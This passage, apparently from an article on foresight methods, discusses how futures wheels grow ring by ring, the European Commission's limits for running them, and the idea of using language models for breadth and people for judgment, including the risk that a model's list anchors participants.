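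The number of consequences also grows quickly with each ring. If each item has five consequences, the first three rings contain 5, 25 and 125, or 155 in all. One of the models' wheels for the companion chatbot had 19 consequences in the first ring, 60 in the second and 100 in the third. Glenn calls the result of an undisciplined session "intellectual spaghetti". Under the European Commission's instructions for running a wheel, each participant adds only one or two items at a time, and the group keeps the two most interesting items in each category before an optional third ring. These limits make the wheel readable, but the most interesting consequences may be the most dramatic, so groups that care about probability should choose by likelihood and severity instead.

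Glenn concedes that a wheel is only as good as the collective judgment of the people who draw it, and the missing environmental risks support his point. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using models for breadth and people for judgment. That seems sensible if participants write down their own ideas before seeing the models' list. Otherwise the list may influence them, and nobody will know what they would have thought of without it.
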